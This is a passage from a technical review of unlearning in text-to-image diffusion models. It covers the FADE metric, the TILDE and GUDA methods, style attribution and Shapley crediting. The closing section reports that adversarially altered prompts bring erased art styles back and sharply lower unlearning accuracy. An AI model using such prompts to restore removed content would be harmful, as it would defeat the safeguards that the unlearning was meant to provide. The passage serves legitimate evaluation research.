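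$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{oracle}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{unlearned}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{oracle}}(x \mid c)}\right]$$

Calculating the exact probability of a picture under a diffusion model takes far too much computation, because the model could reach that picture through countless sequences of half-finished images. The ELBO (evidence lower bound), a lower bound on the log-probability, is easier to compute. Apart from constants and a small final term, it is a weighted sum of the errors the network makes when it predicts the noise in the picture, which are the same errors that training reduces.

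The true log-probability equals the ELBO plus an unknown gap. Cho and colleagues assume that the gap is about the same for both models, so that it cancels when they subtract one from the other, and that the final terms are about equal too. That leaves

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x \mid c)} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sum_{t>1} \gamma_t \left(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{unlearned}}(x_t, c, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{oracle}}(x_t, c, t)\|^2\right)\right]$$

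where the weights $\gamma_t$ depend only on how much noise each step involves. In practice, the evaluator adds known noise to a picture, runs both networks on the result, and subtracts one error from the other. Cho and colleagues do this at 100 evenly spaced time steps. The formula for $\gamma_t$ gives the greatest weight to the steps with the least noise, where only fine detail is left to predict, so small faults in texture can count for a lot.

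Cho and colleagues justify the equal gaps by pointing out that the two models have the same architecture and largely the same training data. This argument is reasonable for two oracles, or for an oracle and the full model, but weaker for an unlearned model. ESD trains the network to output something other than the noise in the picture, and EraseDiff trains it to output unrelated noise. After such training, the network's error on a picture may be a poor guide to how often the model would draw it.

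Neither half of FADE can be negative if the probabilities are exact, but the estimates sometimes are, because of sampling noise and the approximation. If one half came out at +50 and the other at −50, they would cancel and two very different models would look identical. Cho and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each half before adding them. However, a large negative value, which would be a sign that the approximation has failed, then also counts as distance. Publishing the two halves separately, with their signs, would let readers check for this.

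### A toy case

Imagine that every picture is a single number and that each model draws its numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each half of FADE is then half the squared gap between the two means, so the total is

$$\text{FADE} = (\mu_{\text{unlearned}} - \mu_{\text{oracle}})^2$$

If the oracle is at 0 and the full model is at 3, the full model's score is 9. A classifier that labels every output above 1.5 as "Van Gogh" finds the style in 93 percent of the full model's outputs and 7 percent of the oracle's.

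Suppose an unlearning method pushes the full model down to −5. The classifier finds no Van Goghs, so unlearning accuracy (UA) rises from 7 percent to 100, which is better than the oracle's 93. But FADE rises from 9 to 25 because the method has overshot the oracle.

FADE doesn't show the direction of an error. A model at −3, which has lost the style, would score 9, the same as the untouched model at 3, which still has all of it. An evaluator also needs UA to tell them apart.

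A loss of variety can produce much larger scores. If a model's outputs have the same mean as the oracle's but only a tenth of the spread, FADE is 49. With a hundredth of the spread, it is about 5,000, because the model gives almost no probability to most of the oracle's outputs.

### Results for Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh

Cho and colleagues removed each of the three styles separately from a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas. Each cell below lists the results for Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, in that order. The oracle's FADE scores come from comparing two oracles trained with different seeds.

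| Model | UA (%) | Accuracy on other styles (%) | FID | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 / 0 / 0 | 98 / 98 / 98 | 49 / 49 / 49 | 84 / 86 / 108 |
| Oracle | 100 / 99 / 99 | 93 / 93 / 93 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 0.3 / 1.0 / 1.9 |
| ESD | 100 / 100 / 100 | 75 / 81 / 72 | 63 / 67 / 68 | 181 / 176 / 209 |
| EraseDiff | 99 / 100 / 98 | 72 / 76 / 66 | 73 / 75 / 79 | 335 / 342 / 328 |
| SalUn | 74 / 89 / 26 | 87 / 92 / 94 | 60 / 62 / 59 | 215 / 213 / 217 |
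| ScissorHands | 77 / 97 / 88 | 45 / 70 / 51 | 109 / 91 / 102 | 172 / 186 / 149 |

Every unlearning method left the model farther from the oracle than the full model was, even though the full model still draws all three styles. EraseDiff roughly quadrupled the distance for Monet while scoring 99 percent on unlearning accuracy (UA). ESD and the oracle both score 99 or 100 percent on UA, so UA doesn't show a meaningful difference between them, but they are more than 170 points apart on FADE.

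Overshooting, as in the toy case, seems to explain the results so far, but not SalUn's. After SalUn was used to remove Van Gogh's style, the classifier still found it in 74 percent of the images, yet FADE was twice the full model's. If SalUn had left 74 percent of the images unchanged and replaced the rest with images like the oracle's, FADE could have been at most about 80, but it was 217. Either SalUn changed the images in some other way, or the approximation failed.

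SalUn's FADE scores also hardly vary with how much of the style is left. They stay between 213 and 217 across the three styles, while its UA ranges from 26 to 89 percent. EraseDiff's FADE scores stay between 328 and 342. FADE seems to depend more on the unlearning method than on how completely it removed the style, and general damage to the images is a likely reason. FID supports this explanation, because it is almost identical for the full model and the oracle but higher for every unlearned model.

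However, damage doesn't consistently raise FADE. ScissorHands has the lowest FADE of the four methods for Monet and Van Gogh, but also the worst FID and by far the worst accuracy on other styles, so choosing by FADE alone would select the method that did the most harm elsewhere.

To help sort this out, an evaluator could apply each unlearning method to the oracle itself, to remove a style that the oracle never learned from the benchmark, and measure the distance between the result and the untouched oracle. The oracle would have none of the filter's style to remove, so most of that distance would be a side effect of the method.

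The evidence also covers only three styles, three seeds and one base model. The oracles share a starting checkpoint and are missing two extra styles. These factors are unlikely to explain gaps this large, but they make it hard to say what score a good method should reach.

### What a style-free picture gives away

Part of the distance reflects a visible difference in the pictures. ESD and EraseDiff produce plain pictures where the oracle applies its substitute style, so the unlearned models and the oracle assign low probability to each other's pictures, and FADE should be high.

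Cho and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods train the model. Both teach it to ignore the style's name by imitating either what it draws without a prompt or its plain pictures. This causes the Streisand effect described earlier, in which a plain picture reveals that the style was removed.

Other researchers raise the same concern about deleted data in general. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) warns that visibly abnormal responses to particular prompts can help an attacker work out which training examples were deleted. It measures abnormality by having an AI model judge how normal the images look next to a reference set. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies the idea to classifiers, where accuracy on forgotten examples should match the oracle's and anything lower is "itself a detectable deviation".

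Even when an unlearned model's outputs match the oracle's, people with access to its weights can still detect the removal. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified erased concepts by comparing a model's weights before and after the edit, without generating any images. Both sets of weights are available whenever someone publishes an edited version of an openly released model.

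How much it matters that a removal can be detected depends on who asked for it. A painter who has publicly demanded to be taken out of a model loses nothing if people can tell that it happened, but someone who asked for private photographs to be deleted might lose a great deal.

### TILDE and the smallest change that removes a style

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, propose a different target. They also call a model trained without the unwanted data the gold standard, but since such a model is usually unavailable, they aim for the smallest change to the original model that suppresses the concept. Formally, they look for the distribution $p$ that minimises

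$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[E(x)\right] \le \delta$$

where $E(x)$ measures how strongly a picture shows the unwanted concept and $\delta$ is the amount they will tolerate. The solution has a simple form:

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x \mid c)\, e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

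Each picture's new probability is proportional to its original probability times a factor that shrinks as $E(x)$ grows. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Suppose a prompt for a wheat field originally gives 70 percent Van Gogh lookalikes, 20 percent watercolours and 10 percent photographs. With a strong penalty on the lookalikes, the new model gives about 67 percent watercolours and 33 percent photographs. The ratio of watercolours to photographs stays at two to one, without anyone having to choose a replacement style.

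The method computes $E(x)$ with CLIP. It averages a picture's similarity to short descriptions such as "Van Gogh style" and applies no penalty below a threshold, 0.20 for styles, to protect pictures that look only faintly like a Van Gogh. Above the threshold, the penalty grows exponentially. Training then adds a LoRA adapter, which learns how far each denoising step should depart from the original model's so that the finished pictures follow the new distribution.

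For a prompt that names the style, this target can be very different from the oracle. Multiplying probabilities changes only how often the model draws pictures it could already draw. The full model in the original UnlearnCanvas study drew the requested style 98.8 percent of the time. If a penalty eliminated all those pictures, only the other 1.2 percent, the full model's mistakes, would remain. In the toy case, removing everything above 1.5 from a bell curve centred on 3 leaves numbers that average about 1.1, just below the classifier's threshold, while the oracle's average is 0.

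The style results below are averages over three styles. Qwen2.5-VL classified each picture by whether it showed the concept. MACE is a method for erasing many concepts at once, and Meta-Unlearning is meant to stop a model from relearning erased concepts.

| Method | Style removed (%) | Related styles kept (%) | Unrelated content kept (%) | FID | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 88 | 76 | 84 | 9.6 | 130 |
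| UCE | 29 | 93 | 87 | 14.8 | 138 |
| ScissorHands | 80 | 17 | 30 | 171.3 | 150 |
| Concept Ablation | 86 | 72 | 87 | 7.3 | 152 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 70 | 71 | 82 | 9.5 | 200 |
| EraseDiff | 32 | 85 | 88 | 6.8 | 287 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 69 | 27 | 56 | 21.9 | 40,435 |
| MACE | 100 | 3 | 1 | 181.1 | 67,370 |

TILDE has the lowest FADE and the best balance between removing the style and keeping related ones. Concept Ablation nearly matches it on the accuracy figures. UCE is only eight points behind TILDE on FADE, but it left the style visible in 71 percent of the images, so a low score can mean a method did very little. George and colleagues give no FADE score for the full model and no comparison between two oracles, so it is hard to tell whether an eight-point lead is meaningful.

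Cho and colleagues' results provide a rough comparison. Averaged over the three styles, their scores were 189 for ESD, 335 for EraseDiff and 169 for ScissorHands, all within about 20 percent of the ones in this table. Their full model, which has unlearned nothing, averaged 93. If the full model would score about the same here, TILDE, at 130, is further from the oracle than the full model is.

The two highest FADE scores are hard to interpret because the measure has no upper bound. MACE and ScissorHands both wrecked the model, with FIDs of 181 and 171, yet their FADE scores differ by a factor of about 450. A collapse in variety, as in the toy case, could explain MACE's score, but the published average doesn't show whether that happened. A single extreme style could also have produced that average, for example if MACE scored 150 on two styles and about 202,000 on the third. Reporting each style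 separately, or the median, would be more informative.

George and colleagues explain in the appendix that they built a separate oracle for each of Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet by fine-tuning a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas without that one style. This is a fairer comparison than using oracles that lack all three styles.

Two details of the set-up make the table harder to interpret. The accuracy figures average cartoon style, Van Gogh and Monet, but the appendix says that FADE averages Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet. The appendix also says in one place that all the experiments adapt Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in another that unlearning began from a version fine-tuned on every UnlearnCanvas style. If any method started from the released version, part of its distance from the oracle would come from not having been trained on the other 59 filters.

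George and colleagues avoided the benchmark's own classifier because they found that it generalised poorly to pictures in a painter's actual style, as opposed to Fotor's version of it. This supports the suspicion that an oracle's near-perfect UA shows only that the oracle can't reproduce Fotor's filter.

TILDE takes three to five hours per concept on an A100 GPU, and the oracles trained for GUDA took about 2.7 hours each on a faster H100. Training the oracle on this benchmark therefore takes about as much compute as approximating it. TILDE would be useful for models that are too expensive to retrain.

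### Other ways to compare a model with an oracle

FADE compares pictures from a small number of models, while KLoM, a measure from *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), compares many training runs. The researchers train 100 oracles without the forget set, and 100 full models from which they then unlearn it. For every data point, they record the classification margin, a measure of how strongly a classifier favours the correct label, in all 200 models. They sort each group's margins into a histogram with 20 bins and calculate the KL divergence between the two histograms.

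KLoM accounts for the variation between oracles, so the same shift in an unlearned model counts for less on an example where the oracles disagree widely than on one where they all agree. It was designed for classifiers, but for an image generator, the error in predicting the noise in a fixed picture could replace the classification margin. At GUDA's rate, 200 fine-tuning runs would take about 540 GPU-hours for a single style, not counting the unlearning itself. That is practical for one or two styles as a check on FADE.

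*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* also uses KL divergence on the forget set, but reports it alongside signed differences in accuracy between the oracle and the unlearned model. The sign shows whether the model forgot too little or too much, which FADE can't show.

All these measures depend on the inputs the evaluator chooses. Yang and Yeung tested this with language models and invented facts. Some unlearned models looked close to the oracle on questions worded as in training. When the facts were reworded, those models still gave them about 17 times the probability that a model that never learned them would. A FADE score computed only from prompts that end in "in Van Gogh style" could be misleading for the same reason, so an evaluator should also compute it for prompts that describe the style without naming it.

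Yang and Yeung also built a model that kept all its knowledge but had a fixed penalty on the answers it was meant to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, it passed every output-based test because the penalty happened to bring its answers close to the oracle's. Closeness to an oracle is therefore evidence of how a model behaves on the tested prompts, but much weaker evidence that the data's influence has gone from the weights.

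An evaluator can also fail to notice a real removal. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models to see whether an evaluator could detect that a model had been retrained without one example. Many of these deletions left no reliable trace in the predictions. For 7.8 percent of the examples, the evaluator detected the deletion only after looking at more of the network's internal activity. Leaving out 400 pictures in one style has a far more visible effect, so this is mainly a problem for small removals.

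Luo and colleagues also ask whether a score is specific to the thing removed. An evaluator should detect the deletion of Van Gogh when Van Gogh is missing and rarely when another style is. Suppose the evaluator uses the same $d$ measurements for all $n$ styles, with a different weighted sum of them to detect each one. If each sum must respond to other deletions at most $\rho$ times as strongly as to its own, then

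$$d \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}$$

For the 60 styles in UnlearnCanvas and $\rho = 0.1$, that means at least 38 measurements, so a handful of summary scores are not enough, however they are combined.

To test whether FADE is specific to the forgotten style, an evaluator with an oracle for every style could measure the unlearned model's distance to each of them. On Van Gogh prompts, a model that has properly unlearned Van Gogh should be closer to the Van Gogh oracle than to the Monet or Crayon oracle. If it is about equally far from all of them, general damage to the model probably accounts for most of the score.

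Luo and colleagues avoid FADE's approximations by using a task so small that they can calculate every probability. Their training set contains every combination of several colours and shapes once, much like the grid of styles and objects in UnlearnCanvas. Removing "red circle" should leave all the other pairs equally likely. They tested 20 baselines and found that only retraining from scratch worked for every pair. The difficulty of estimating probabilities for images therefore can't fully explain the poor results on UnlearnCanvas.

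### Is the oracle the right goal?

The case for using the oracle is strongest when someone makes a claim about training data. If a company tells an artist that a model no longer reflects their pictures, the obvious comparison is with a model that was never trained on them.

The same comparison can be misleading when the goal is to stop a model from producing something. In Bogen and colleagues' Mickey Mouse example, the oracle still drew the character. An oracle could likewise still draw in an artist's style if copies and imitations remain in its training data. FADE would then penalise an unlearned model for no longer drawing in that style, even though the artist wanted it to stop.

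The oracle's brown and blue waves also seem to have little value in themselves. Someone who asks for a Van Gogh and can't have one would probably prefer an ordinary painting, which is roughly what Concept Ablation aims to provide. For that purpose, TILDE's target is more sensible than the oracle, because it defines what should disappear and otherwise changes as little as possible. It also penalizes any picture that looks like a Van Gogh, even if the prompt doesn't name him.

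But TILDE's target does not depend on where the remaining pictures came from. A landscape that falls just below the CLIP threshold may be heavily influenced by Van Gogh's paintings, and the method leaves it unchanged by design. Bogen and colleagues note that a request to delete personal data under European privacy law may have nothing to do with suppressing outputs, so a model that met TILDE's target perfectly could still fail to honour such a request.

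FADE is therefore a harsh test for ESD, whose designers said they weren't trying to unlearn particular training data. It is a fairer test for SalUn and TILDE, since both papers call retraining the gold standard. Even for those two, a high FADE score on Van Gogh prompts casts doubt only on whether the training data's influence has gone. UA and human judges can test more directly whether the model has stopped imitating him.

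The two goals conflict mainly on prompts for the forgotten style. Given a prompt for a dog in the Cubism style, an oracle that lacks only Van Gogh should behave almost exactly like the full model, so both goals require the unlearned model to draw nearly the same picture as before. Cho and colleagues note that FADE also works on retained data, but neither they nor George and colleagues report a separate score for the styles meant to be kept, which would be useful for assessing either goal.

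## Using unlearned models in place of oracles to trace a style's influence

An oracle can also help estimate how much the training images in one style contributed to a single generated picture. An artist might want to know this about an image that looks like their work, and so might a company that wants to share revenue with the people who supplied its training data. Murata and colleagues trained their 16 oracles to make this estimate for styles in UnlearnCanvas, then tested whether unlearned models would yield the same estimates with less computation. The comparison also tests unlearning, since an unlearned model can replace an oracle only if it behaves like one.

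### Scoring a style by leaving it out

Murata and colleagues ask how much worse the model would explain a picture if one style had been absent from its training. A model explains a picture well, in this sense, if it gives the picture a high probability. They estimate that probability with the ELBO, as FADE does, and score style $k$ for a picture $x$ with prompt $c$ as

$$\text{score}_k(x) = \text{ELBO}_{\text{full}}(x \mid c) - \text{ELBO}_{\text{oracle } k}(x \mid c)$$

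where oracle $k$ is the model trained without style $k$.

Suppose the full model draws a dog with soft watercolour edges, and someone wants to know which of three styles influenced it. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Model | ELBO of the picture | Score of the missing style |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −1,000 | |
| Oracle without Blue Blooming | −1,030 | 30 |
| Oracle without Cold Warm | −1,012 | 12 |
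| Oracle without Crayon | −998 | −2 |

Blue Blooming ranks first because the model fits the picture much worse without it. Cold Warm, which also has a watercolour effect, is credited with some influence. Crayon's score is slightly negative, probably only because the style had no influence and two training runs never give exactly the same model.

The scores measure only the influence of the benchmark's own pictures, so all three could be close to zero if the watercolour edges came mostly from pretraining.

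### How GUDA replaces the oracles

GUDA makes one unlearned copy of the full model for each style and uses it in the formula instead of the oracle. It can reuse the copies for every later picture, so it only has to unlearn each style once. The difficult part is choosing what the copy should learn to do with pictures and prompts in the missing style.

For generators that take no prompts, GUDA uses ReTrack, the method by Shi and colleagues that redirects forgotten pictures towards retained ones. Take a forgotten picture that the training program has mixed with noise to give $x_t$. Some retained pictures could have produced the same mixture with a different draw of noise, and ReTrack gives each retained picture $x_r$ a weight according to how likely that is:

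$$w(x_r) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_r\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The weights fall so quickly with distance that GUDA uses only the ten nearest pictures as targets.

This doesn't carry over to a text-to-image model, because removing a style from the training data also removes its prompts. Without the Abstractionism pictures, no caption for that style remains, even if individual words from its description occur elsewhere. ReTrack would then have no retained picture to denoise towards for an Abstractionism prompt. An oracle still generates a picture from such a prompt, and the unlearned model has to imitate that output.

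GUDA approximates it by redirecting the prompt to a retained style. For each forgotten picture with caption $c_f$, it keeps the object and replaces the style words with those of another style to make a new caption, $c_a$. The unlearned model $\epsilon_\theta$ then trains on

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_f, t) - \epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t, c_a, t)\|^2\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t, c, t)\|^2\right]$$

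The first term trains the model to treat a request for the missing style as a request for the other style. The second keeps its predictions for retained pictures close to the full model's. This closely resembles Concept Ablation, except that the substitute is another style in the collection instead of plain painting, and it changes at each training step.

GUDA draws the substitute style at random, favouring styles whose descriptions have a high CLIP similarity to that of the missing one. The preference is weak. At the published settings, a style with a similarity of 0.9 would be drawn less than twice as often as one with a similarity of 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, a caption with "light washes, watercolor, atmospheric perspective" becomes one with "contrasting, dynamic shapes, surrealistic", which is not a close match. Since a network trained on squared error learns the average of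 its targets, the unlearned model probably blends many retained styles. The oracles that Cho and colleagues trained produced one consistent substitute for each missing painter, so a blend may only roughly imitate an oracle's output.

### The test on 16 styles

Murata and colleagues generated 320 pictures with the full model, 20 for each of the 16 styles. They used the oracles to rank the 16 styles for each picture, then checked how well other methods reproduced those rankings.

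One competing method measures the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and the training pictures in each style. The other, from *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024), scores training pictures one at a time, and the researchers added up its scores within each style.

| Method | Same top style as the oracles | Overlap between the top threes | Rank correlation | Total time |
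|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 40.5% | 0.24 | 8 h 54 min |
| CLIP similarity | 33.8% | 29.1% | 0.12 | Under 1 min |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.7% | 24.9% | 0.15 | 158 h 33 min |
| Random guessing | 6.25% | 18.75% | 0 | |

The oracles took 46 hours, mostly for training. GUDA's top style matched theirs for 146 of the 320 pictures, 38 more than CLIP similarity's did. When GUDA's top style was wrong, it typically ranked the right one around fourth, judging by the paper's average reciprocal rank. A rank correlation of 0.24 is low, where 1 means the same order throughout, but styles with almost no influence on a picture have no meaningful order anyway.

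This is a more lenient test of unlearning than FADE because only the order of the scores matters. An unlearned model could make every difference ten times too large and still give the right ranking. GUDA's unlearning was also designed specifically to imitate an oracle, unlike ESD or EraseDiff. Even so, GUDA and the oracles ranked different styles as most influential for more than half of the pictures.

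The paper doesn't report how often two sets of oracles would agree, so it is unclear how much of that disagreement comes from the unlearning. When a vague prompt leads the full model to mix styles, two styles might have nearly equal scores, and retraining the oracles with new seeds could reverse their order. Training a second set would take about 43 GPU-hours. GUDA's 45.6 percent would be a poor result if the two sets agreed on 90 percent of the pictures, but close to the best anyone could expect if they agreed on 55 percent.

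Side effects of unlearning could also distort the ranking. If unlearning Bricks damaged the model more than unlearning other styles did, the resulting model would fit every picture poorly, and Bricks would seem to influence all of them. An evaluator could check for this by averaging the Bricks score over pictures clearly unrelated to Bricks. If the average is well above zero, subtracting it from each Bricks score would remove some of the bias.

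Murata and colleagues also tried two simpler redirections with the same training settings. When they picked the substitute style at random, agreement was 44.7 percent, a difference of three pictures. When they removed the style words from the prompt, so that the model learned to draw just the object, agreement fell to 40.0 percent. This drop fits the earlier evidence that oracles draw a substitute style.

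The rank correlations were 0.24 for the method as published, 0.10 for random substitutes and 0.12 for stripping, so by this measure a random substitute is no better than none. The published method has only a mild preference for similar styles, so it is odd that its correlation is more than double that for random substitutes. Without repeated runs, some of these differences may be due to chance.

On this benchmark, unlearning a style with GUDA took about 27 minutes, against 2.7 hours for an oracle. The saving is not dramatic, since an evaluator who has time for the first usually has time for the second, at least for a few styles. It would matter far more for a model trained from random weights on billions of pictures, but then nobody could check GUDA's results against an oracle.

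### How much depends on the unlearning method

The CIFAR-10 experiment shows more directly how the quality of the unlearning affects the results. Murata and colleagues trained ten oracles from random weights, each without one class of photograph, and ranked the classes by their influence on 2,048 generated pictures. They also included DAS, which estimates each training picture's influence from the model's gradients, and averaged its scores within each class.

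| Method | Same top class as the oracles, by ELBO | Same top class, by a fuller likelihood estimate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA with ReTrack | 72.7% | 64.5% | 2 h 2 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 63.9% | 35 h 24 min |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 58.8% | Under 1 min |
| GUDA with ESD | 61.9% | 54.4% | 1 h 33 min |

Both versions of GUDA use the same preservation term and differ mainly in how they forget. The ReTrack version, whose target comes from retained pictures, beat the ESD version by almost 11 points. The ESD version did worse than CLIP similarity, which doesn't use the generator. An unlearned model that is a poor substitute for the oracle can therefore be less informative than a direct comparison of pictures.

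The strength of the unlearning mattered as much as the choice of method. Cutting training from 20 passes through the data to 10 reduced ReTrack's agreement from 72.7 to 61.0 percent, and cutting the weight on forgetting to a tenth of its usual value reduced it to 52.0 percent. The researchers could see which settings worked because they had the oracles, but someone using GUDA to avoid training oracles would have to guess the settings or hope that those from a smaller model carried over.

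DAS came within about a point of GUDA, though it took 17 times as long. This weakens the paper's argument that scores for single pictures can't add up to a good score for a group. DAS was sensitive to its settings, with agreement as low as 29.3 percent at one of them. It is missing from the published comparison on UnlearnCanvas, where a well-tuned version would have been an informative competitor.

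The researchers used the fuller likelihood estimate in the table to check whether the ELBO is a good enough stand-in for the log-probability. This estimate treats the denoising process as a continuous flow, so they could calculate how the probability changes along the way. For the same full model and oracles, its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the ELBO scores, and the two sets gave the same top class for 68.3 percent of the pictures.

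Even with real oracles, the class identified as most influential changed for almost a third of the pictures when the researchers changed how they measured probability. Some of that is noise in the fuller estimate, which was unreliable until they gave every model the same batches of images and the same random seeds. Still, it suggests caution about any single score, including a FADE score, since FADE relies on the same substitution. The four methods in the table rank in the same order under both measures, which supports the comparison between them. No equivalent check exists for the Stable Diffusion experiment.

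In the earlier experiment with 5 percent of the pictures in the wrong class, GUDA still scored slightly higher than DAS, at 67.3 percent against 66.6.

### Attribution by unlearning single pictures

The method by Wang and colleagues did no better than guessing at picking the top style on UnlearnCanvas, but it was designed for a different question. They wanted to find the individual training pictures behind a generated one. The obvious way would be to unlearn each training picture in turn and see how much worse the model then explains the generated picture, which is impractical with 100,000 training pictures. They reversed the procedure. Their method unlearns the generated picture, $\hat{x}$, and then checks which training pictures the model explains worse than before:

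$$\text{influence}(x_i) = L(x_i;\, \theta_{\text{without } \hat{x}}) - L(x_i;\, \theta_{\text{full}})$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, so a large increase suggests that the model used the same knowledge for both pictures. The method changes only the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ and discourages changes to weights that matter for the rest of the data. Without that restraint, it did no better than random selection.

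Wang and colleagues tested their method by retraining a model built from about 118,000 everyday photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500 photographs that the method ranked highest and trained a new model from random weights. The new model's loss on the generated picture rose by 0.0056 on average, compared with 0.0035 when they removed 500 random photographs. Their method beat every competitor on this measure, though D-TRAK, another gradient-based method, was close behind at 0.0054.

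In the UnlearnCanvas test, Murata and colleagues scored only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style because scoring them all would have taken about 3,100 hours. They conclude that unlearning a single picture doesn't capture the effect of removing a group. Wang and colleagues had warned that their own scores miss interactions between pictures.

The particular algorithm may also be to blame. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) tested several attribution methods on ArtBench10, a collection of artworks. For each of 20 generated pictures, the researchers used each method to select the training pictures it estimated to be most influential, up to 2 percent of the collection. They removed these, retrained the model, and generated the 20 pictures again from the same starting noise. If a method has found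 the right training pictures, removing them should change the results more than removing random ones.

They summarised this with a score that is 0.5 for random choices and 1 for perfect separation. The method by Wang and colleagues scored 0.510, CLIP similarity 0.654 and DAS 0.762. The paper's own method, MUCS, scored 0.843, even though it works by unlearning the generated picture, as Wang and colleagues' method does.

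MUCS keeps training on the original data during unlearning, and stops when the network does about as badly on the generated picture as an untrained one would. It measures the loss before and after unlearning with the same draws of noise, because the loss on one picture varies so much with the noise that it can hide the small change caused by unlearning. Of these choices, this one mattered most in tests on everyday photographs, where using different noise lowered the scores by 19 percent on average. MUCS has not been tested against the UnlearnCanvas oracles, so adding up its scores by style might do much better than 4.7 percent.

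This approach is also slow. An improved version of the 2024 method needs about two hours to trace one generated picture through 100,000 training pictures. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to seconds by running the slow method on 5,000 generated pictures in advance and training an image search to reproduce its rankings. This is a sensible way to speed up attribution, but the search also learns to reproduce the slow method's mistakes.

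### Crediting artists with Shapley values

Leaving out one group at a time can understate a style's influence, even with perfect oracles. Suppose two watercolour styles are nearly identical, and a model trained on both gives a picture an ELBO of −100. The ELBO is −102 if only one style is left out, because the model can still learn from the other, and −140 if both are left out. Each style gets a score of 2, although together they account for 40.

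The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this by considering every combination of contributors. If $v(S)$ is the value obtained with only the contributors in $S$, then contributor $i$ out of $n$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

In the example, adding the first style to nothing raises the ELBO by 38, and adding it to the second raises it by 2. The first style's share is the average, 20, and the second style also gets 20. The shares add up to the full 40, which makes the rule attractive for dividing money. The drawback is that 16 styles have 65,536 combinations, and each would need its own training run.

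Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, made this practical by sampling some of the combinations, shrinking the model and briefly fine-tuning the smaller version on each one. They divided the 90th-percentile aesthetic score of a batch of generated pictures among 258 Post-Impressionist artists, using an automatic model to rate the pictures.

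To test the credits, they trained models on pictures by random halves of the artists and checked whether the artists' combined credits predicted which models would score higher. The rank correlation was 0.61 for Shapley values and 0.04 for leaving out one artist at a time. The second figure isn't surprising, because an average artist in this collection supplied about 19 of the 5,000 pictures, and removing so few probably changes the score less than it varies between training runs. Removing a whole UnlearnCanvas style and looking at pictures drawn in that style gives a much clearer signal, so the result doesn't imply that GUDA's oracles are equally uninformative.

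*SurrogateSHAP* involves no retraining. To estimate what a model trained on half the artists would produce, it has the full model generate pictures for those artists only. On the same 258 artists, but with a different training set-up and the average aesthetic score as the measure, the credit it gave artists correlated at 0.39 with the results of actual training, compared with 0.19 for the method by Lin and colleagues and about zero for leaving out one artist. The shortcut assumes that removing some artists barely changes how the model draws the others. It also doesn't estimate what the model would draw for an artist it hadn't seen, which is what an oracle is meant to show.

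Both methods divide credit for the model's output as a whole. They can identify which artists make its pictures more attractive on average, but not which artists influenced a particular picture. A painter of gloomy interiors could have influenced an image and still receive negative credit, because the rating model gives higher scores to bright colours.

*AME* (2026) applies Shapley values to a single picture, using CLIP similarity to the picture as the value. As the paper acknowledges, even unrelated images have some CLIP similarity, so a contributor whose work had no bearing on the picture still receives some credit. *AME* reduces the credit that weak contributors receive in the smallest combinations, but this doesn't address the cause of the problem. A value based on how well a model explains the picture would be closer to the question artists are asking.

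Murata and colleagues suggest extending their score in this direction. This would require models that have each forgotten a different combination of styles, but their experiments so far remove one style at a time.

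## Testing whether a removed style can come back

A model can pass the style classifier's test and still be able to draw like Van Gogh, because unlearning accuracy (UA) covers only the prompts an evaluator tries. When ESD removes an artist, for example, it leaves many of the weights that produce swirls and thick paint unchanged. Someone may get the style back by activating those weights without the artist's name, or by restoring their link to the name.

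Something similar happens in classifiers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that many unlearning methods look successful mainly because the network's internal features no longer line up with the final layer that picks the label.

Researchers look for hidden knowledge in image generators by rewording the prompt, changing the starting noise, asking for further removals or briefly retraining the model.

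### Reworded and hostile prompts

A hostile prompt is one that software has altered to bring back forgotten content. When Zhang and colleagues tried such prompts on the nine methods in their benchmark, the UA of every method fell below 60 percent. UCE, SEOT and ScissorHands fell especially steeply, with UCE dropping from above 90 percent to below 50. Concept Ablation and SPM had scored only 61 percent on styles with ordinary prompts, so dropping below 60 need not be a large fall for them.

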